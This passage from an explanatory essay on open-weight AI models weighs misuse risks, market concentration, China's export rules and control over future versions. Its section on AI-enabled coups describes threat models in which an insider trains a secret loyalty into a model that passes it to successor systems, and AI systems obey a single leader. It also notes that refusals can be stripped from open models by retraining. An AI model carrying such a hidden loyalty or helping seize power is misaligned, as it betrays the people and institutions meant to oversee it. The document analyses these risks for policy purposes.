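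Evidence from real attacks is harder to interpret. In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that even an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have been "more or less fine". GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little sign that much had changed. He expected attacks to accelerate, but did not expect a step change. A wave of serious flaws in widely used software followed, and people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but he was nervous about it and conceded that "fine" might undersell the expense and hard work ahead.

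He deserves credit for making a testable prediction. But the number of reported flaws is a poor test of it, because defenders who search their own code with AI also report flaws. A better test would be to count successful attacks by the model used, but victims seldom know which model an attacker used.

These results weaken the 2024 finding that open models added little risk in this area. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and would pay to use them. Defenders still have access to better closed models, but they are finding flaws much faster than they can fix them.

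### Biological misuse

Researchers have mostly studied biological risk by comparing people who have a language model with people who have only the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two such studies from early 2024, one by the research organisation RAND and one by OpenAI. Neither found that models significantly improved people's access to the information needed for an attack. OpenAI's study had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates, and the small improvement it measured could have been due to chance.

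Models have since become much better at biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models beat its baseline for PhD-level experts by up to 60% on open-ended questions and could help with problems in the laboratory. In a trial Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, participants with the model scored about two and a half times as high on written plans as those with only the internet.

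*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial that tested whether language models help novices carry out laboratory work, rather than just plan it. The 153 participants attempted tasks chosen to resemble the skills needed to work with viruses. About 5% of those with language models completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers' best estimate was that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it can't rule out a moderate one, and newer models may help more.

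All these studies measure how much a model helps people beyond what they could find on the internet. To find the marginal risk of publishing weights, researchers would also have to compare an open model with a closed one that has its safeguards on, since that is what most people could otherwise use. If those safeguards work, the closed model may help its users little more than a search engine would, and the studies' comparison with the internet gives a fair estimate. If the safeguards fail, publishing weights adds less risk than that comparison suggests. Even a small increase in probability could matter, because the worst outcome is a pandemic.

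### Two readings of a short lag

Supporters of open weights can find a lag of four to seven months reassuring. By the time an open model reaches a given ability, closed models have had it for months, so the release adds little new. Defenders who can use the latest closed models also stay ahead of anyone who relies on open ones.

AISI draws the opposite lesson, treating the lag as the time defenders have to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards, and that time is getting shorter. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance had already warned that AI could dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

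Which reading is right depends largely on how well closed models' safeguards work. If criminals can easily get round them, they have had these abilities since the closed model came out, so the open release adds little, but defenders never had a head start either. If the safeguards work, most criminals get the abilities only when somebody publishes weights, and the release may add a lot however short the lag. The safeguards' effectiveness probably varies by attacker. Government hackers used OpenAI's models in 2024 until the company noticed them, while a less skilled criminal may give up after a few refusals. Mythos Preview was not on general sale, so GLM-5.3 may have been most people's first chance to use a model of roughly that kind.

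Those two models were less than five months apart, which was probably too short a time for defenders. In early November, about seven months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic still knew of fixes for only a small share of the flaws it had reported in open-source software. Maintainers don't have to fix every flaw to make attacks much harder, and they may have dealt with the worst ones first. Still, holding back the weights of a capable model for another six months could help if maintainers spent the time on repairs and no other developer released an equally capable model in the meantime.

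A delay of that length would help much less against biological threats, because even two years might not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

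## Does openness spread control over AI or concentrate it?

Holding back a model's weights leaves the company that built it in sole control for longer. Supporters of open weights and some safety researchers who would limit releases consider this a danger in itself. Both groups warn against "concentration", but they use the word to mean three different things.

Concentration in the market for models means a few companies sell the best ones and can set the price and the rules. Open source advocates and the businesses that buy AI fear this kind of concentration most. Publishing weights affects it directly, because anyone with enough chips can then offer the same model.

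Commons advocates and builders of decentralised AI worry more about who owns the chips and data centres. Publishing weights doesn't add to the supply of chips, and it may increase demand for the ones a few companies already sell or rent out.

Some safety researchers' greatest fear is that a small group will use AI to seize or entrench political power. Dario Amodei worries mainly about authoritarian governments, while others also worry about elected leaders and the heads of AI companies. Open weights could make such a takeover harder in some ways and easier in others.

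Progress on one of these problems does not necessarily help with the others. For example, a hundred companies could compete to sell the same cheap model while all of them run it on one manufacturer's chips and their country's president commands an army of AI-controlled drones.

### Prices, use and adaptation

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies from 2025 which found that open models cost 70 to 90% less than closed models of similar ability. Kimi K3 roughly fits this pattern, since its launch price was about 62% below what Anthropic now charges for Claude Fable 5.2. But most of the companies that offered K3 on its first day charged the same as its developer, Moonshot, so the saving came from Moonshot's low price and not yet from competition among hosts.

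Many customers still pay more for closed models. One of the two studies, by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, examined OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Closed models handled about 80% of the text, although they cost six times as much on average. Some buyers may have needed the best model available, while others may have stayed with a brand they knew. The other study found that the market shares of open and closed models changed with their relative prices and abilities. Open models can therefore hold down the prices of closed ones even if most people never use them.

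Open models make it easier to leave a supplier, because a business that changes hosts keeps the same model and any fine-tuning it has done. A customer who leaves the supplier of a closed model usually has to switch to a different model and test everything again.

The evidence for local adaptation is even stronger. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, though many are just compressed copies, so the figure overstates the amount of original work. It also shows how many people depend on one company for the model they build on.

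Finally, no single company can decide for everyone what an open model will refuse to do. DeepSeek trained its R1 model to avoid subjects that Chinese censors forbid. Within weeks of R1's release in January 2025, the American search company Perplexity published a version retrained to discuss them. Only the developer could have done this with a closed model. People can also retrain open models to remove refusals that protect others.

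### Open and closed releases in the bond market

Björkegren looked for signs that investors expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently. The study builds on work by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who examined yields on American government bonds, the annual return investors get for lending to the government. In theory, people who expect AI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, have less reason to save, so long-term yields should rise. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields instead fell around major releases, almost all of which were of closed models. Together, the releases of 2023 and 2024 were associated with yields about 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, a large effect given an average yield of about 4.25%.

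Björkegren added open models, bringing the total to 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025, and measured how yields changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release, rose by about the same amount around the typical open release, and barely changed across all 47 releases together. Because some of the periods overlapped, Björkegren also ran a regression that allowed for several releases at once, and found the same pattern, slightly stronger.

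Open models also tend to be less capable, and many are Chinese, so something other than the licence might explain the result. But Björkegren found no meaningful difference by models' test scores or distance from the frontier, or between Chinese and other open models.

Bond yields may have risen around open model releases because investors expect these models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or because companies borrow money to run them themselves. The study's results can't separate these explanations. The study also assumes that developers' choice of release dates is unrelated to anything else that affects bond yields. In some tests, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend.

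Share prices would be better evidence about concentration. If big technology companies' shares fell after open releases, that would suggest investors expected those companies to lose some market power. Björkegren saw hints of this but considered the data too noisy. The sample also leaves out Moonshot and Z.ai, two of the companies that have since put the most pressure on American prices. For now, the study gives reason to doubt that investors treat open and closed releases alike, but it offers little evidence about who controls AI.

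### Widder, Whittaker and West's objection

In a 2024 *Nature* article, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known case that openness can strengthen the companies it is supposed to weaken. Whittaker runs Signal, the non-profit messaging service, and West helps lead the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. In an earlier version, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), the three argued that people were applying the promises of open-source software to AI, although AI depends on costly resources "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies".

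Critics accept that an open model can be easier to examine, reuse and extend, but object that it is only one part of what a company needs to compete.

| Layer | Who has the advantage | What remains after the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The few companies that can afford to train large ones | Others can adapt this model, but the developer decides whether to release the next |
| Data | Companies that have collected or licensed the most | Most developers still keep their data private |
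| Labour | Companies that can pay many people to label data and rate answers | Competitors have to hire their own workers |
| Development tools | Meta and Google, which created the main free ones | Outsiders' work still fits the creators' systems best |
| Computing power | Nvidia and the large cloud companies | Users still have to buy or rent chips |

The argument about tools is the least obvious, because the main ones are free and open source. Meta created PyTorch, which most AI researchers use, and handed it to a foundation in 2022. Google created its rival, TensorFlow. Both companies benefit when recruits already know their tools and when outsiders' inventions work with their systems. Mark Zuckerberg told investors much the same about PyTorch in 2023. Nvidia's CUDA, the software that most AI programs use to run on its chips, is proprietary and designed only for those chips, so a developer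 who wants to switch to another company's chips may have to rewrite a lot of code.

Android is a good precedent. Google gave away the code of its phone operating system, and many companies made Android phones, but Google kept control of the parts that made money. Phone makers that wanted Google's app store also had to install its search engine and browser. The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for this in 2018.

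Widder, Whittaker and West want antitrust enforcement and privacy law, and expect openness to achieve little without them. They do not recommend closed models as an alternative to open ones.

### Replies to the objection

The objection combines two claims. The first, that open weights do not by themselves redistribute chips, data or workers, is supported by strong evidence. The second is that talk of openness makes concentration worse. To show that a release does this, a critic would have to compare it with what would have happened without it. If Meta had kept its Llama weights private, Nvidia and the cloud companies would have had the same chips, and outsiders would have had one fewer model. Openness can still do harm if governments come to believe it frees them from enforcing competition law, but that is an argument against relying on openness too much.

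Foster (2025) gives a partial reply in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, which treats releasing an open model as a kind of outsourcing, because the developer leaves other firms to turn it into products. Foster shares much of the criticism of the leading companies but argues that even a partly open model can cut other firms' costs and help their staff learn, whatever the developer's motives. Foster also expects openness to last, because companies use it to compete for technological leadership. Meta's policy changes in 2026 only partly fit this prediction, because competition led it to close its best model as well as publish others.

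The models China has released since January 2025 challenge the argument about computing power more seriously. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. In 2025, America's four biggest technology firms put at least $350 billion into AI, more than eight times as much as their Chinese equivalents combined. Yet Chinese companies have published models good enough to take customers from the American leaders.

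The releases show that a company can weaken its rivals' hold on the market for models without matching their spending. But they don't show that chips have stopped mattering. Cheung and Wang report that Liang thought the shortage put China two years behind. If Moonshot did distil Claude Fable 5, then Kimi K3 also benefited indirectly from the American chips that trained Fable.

Open weights may also affect the market for chips. When a developer publishes a model, chipmakers can adapt their hardware and software to it without the developer's help. Liang thinks Chinese products are quickly eroding the advantage that CUDA gives Nvidia, though it still takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. If Chinese customers moved from Nvidia to Huawei, the world would have a second large supplier, and control over chips would be less concentrated but still far from widely shared.

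Developers have also found ways to keep some power over open models. Zhipu's head of product strategy, Li Zixuan, said that releasing weights made the company famous and brought in business, and that Americans would not otherwise have trusted a Chinese supplier. Alibaba hopes that Qwen's users will rent its cloud computers. With Qwen 3.8, it followed Moonshot in asking outside hosting companies for a share of their revenue, according to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

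The Chinese government may gain influence as well. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt the models to accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. That would be similar to the effect Widder, Whittaker and West describe for PyTorch, but on a larger scale.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025, is about political power rather than market share. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote it at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI. Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A coup needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and they may refuse. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed in three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

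AI could remove this protection by doing the soldiers' and officials' jobs. Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers. A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey that leader personally. Someone inside a laboratory could train a secret loyalty into a model. If that model helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, perhaps to systems an army later relied on. Finally, a few people could have sole use of a model far better than any other at planning, hacking or designing weapons. This could happen quickly if a laboratory used AI to automate its own research and got far ahead of its competitors.

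Their remedies overlap with open release in some places and conflict with it in others.

| Danger | Their main remedies | Likely effect of publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys one leader | Train government systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup | A leader could have the refusals removed from an open model |
| Secret loyalties | Independent audits and better security inside laboratories | More people could look for a hidden loyalty, especially if the training data were public too |
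| Sole use of a superior model | Disclose its abilities and share access among several independent bodies | The monopoly would end, but criminals and hostile governments would also get the model |

Sharing access among several bodies is a form of structured access, though its purpose is to stop the developer from being the only user. For example, a legislature, the courts and an independent auditor might each have access to the strongest model, so that a president or chief executive could not use it against them unopposed. Open source advocates may object that somebody still chooses who gets access, a choice that an aspiring dictator would try to influence.

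Both sides fear leaving decisions to a single party. Open source advocates do not want one company to be able to refuse a customer, while Davidson and his co-authors want many people, and the AI systems themselves, to be able to refuse an illegal order. Software freedom allows the owner of a copy to remove either kind of refusal.

Publishing weights is also badly timed for preventing a coup. The most dangerous period would be while only the laboratory had the new model, and open-weight developers usually catch up months later. That might be soon enough if progress were steady, but not if the laboratory's lead were growing quickly. Requiring laboratories to report what their unreleased models can do would help earlier.

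### Open weights against a powerful state

Open weights alone would not make citizens equal to an oppressive government, although some supporters of openness hope that citizens with good models could resist one. If a government can run a million copies of a model and an opposition party can run only a hundred copies of the same model, the government can get ten thousand times as much work done. The government also has police, prisons and control of the telephone network.

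The Chinese government's behaviour suggests that it sees little threat in open models. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead it to restrict them, because people have to verify their identity to reach a large audience online and the authorities can probably trace anyone who tries to organise a revolt. The most capable models also need expensive hardware. An engineer at Zhipu similarly told Cheung and Wang that few people had enough computing power to threaten national security with a published model. These same constraints make open weights a weak check on the government.

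Wide access is more useful for protecting people from being cut off from AI. A government that wanted to silence a newspaper could order AI companies to stop serving it, but could not so easily disable a model already on the newspaper's computers. The journalists could keep using it to search leaked documents, translate interviews and protect their systems from hackers. These benefits are modest compared with stopping a coup, but a model somewhat behind the frontier can provide them.

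The risk of arming more people depends much more on how capable the model is. A criminal group needs only one successful attack, so it may gain a lot from a model that would hardly change the balance between a government and its citizens. In a small country with weak institutions, an officer planning a coup might also benefit from a model that no outside company could switch off. These points favour publishing models that help people work independently and holding back for longer those that are unusually useful for attacks. Someone who thinks governments will abuse any power to sort models this way could reasonably accept more risk of misuse.

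### China's undecided policy

Many people outside China now rely on Chinese companies to keep publishing model weights, and those companies need their government's permission to do so. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) warned that state support for open-weight models was not guaranteed to continue.

In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", but he also asked for security and control in the same speech. Webster concludes that the government had not decided how to balance these aims, although some observers took the call for openness as a firm commitment. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that officials were discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu limits on foreign access to the most advanced models.

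Chinese scholars had proposed several ways to strike the balance. Cheung and Wang describe a three-level plan by Chen Bing of Nankai University. Developers would only have to register ordinary open-source technology, while frontier technology would need a security review and face export controls. Technology essential to national security would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid the release of weights that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Some of the Western safety community wants similar limits.

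On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and invited public comments until 15 November. Citing an account linked to state television, Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that the draft catalogue sets three thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or abilities among the world's ten best. It would also ban exports of models trained on what China calls "core data".

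The draft allows a lot of openness. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export and open-source exports would get simplified licences. Technology that is already public would be exempt. Companies had to start registering certain transfers immediately, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so within about a week. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), a Chinese news report, says MiniMax's registration covers recent models and some forthcoming ones.

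Even so, the thresholds cover the models that foreign users would miss most. Judging by the size of its files, Kimi K3 probably has more than 2 trillion parameters. Its published weights would be exempt, but a successor of the same size would not. The "top ten" threshold also moves as AI improves, so a Chinese company's best model would drop below it only once other models overtook it. Companies could still sell foreigners access to a restricted model through a website or app. The draft would therefore make it easier to export a frontier model as a closed service than as weights. The American rule of January 2025 did the reverse, controlling closed weights and exempting published ones.

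The Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was making clear it could stop the supply of open models, but was not doing so. Webster thinks a serious cyberattack or a demonstration that AI could help design a pathogen might persuade Beijing to stop it. Because Chinese developers are usually some months behind American ones, officials may expect new dangers to appear in American models first, which would give them time to block a release. Companies can also withhold weights for commercial reasons. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sold the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only as a service before publishing weights again with Qwen 3.8.

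### Control of a copy and of the next version

People who have downloaded K3 will keep it whatever Moonshot or the Chinese government decides later, and in that sense they control it. Chinese scholars use the same reasoning to explain why their own government needs open weights. A closed Chinese model would keep sensitive data in the country, but the company that owned it could still cut off service.

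That control does not extend to the next version, and an old model loses value as others improve. A hospital may not mind if the model still summarises patients' records as well as it did at first. A security team is worse off, because attackers will soon have a better model.

Neither free software nor open-weight models come with a right to the next version. This mattered less for free software, because users with the source code could write the next version themselves or pay someone to do it. Users of an open-weight model can fine-tune it, but very few can afford to train its successor. The four freedoms therefore give these users less independence than they gave users of GNU or Linux, even when the licence grants all four.

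Public AI and training over the internet are two attempts to close this gap, but neither has yet produced a frontier model. For now, users are safest when several developers in different countries publish good weights. Meta's and Reflection's releases in the autumn of 2026 made a Chinese ban less threatening than it would have been in July. But Meta had stopped publishing its best models in April, so anyone who switches from Qwen to Muse Spark Open still depends on whether Meta releases the next one.
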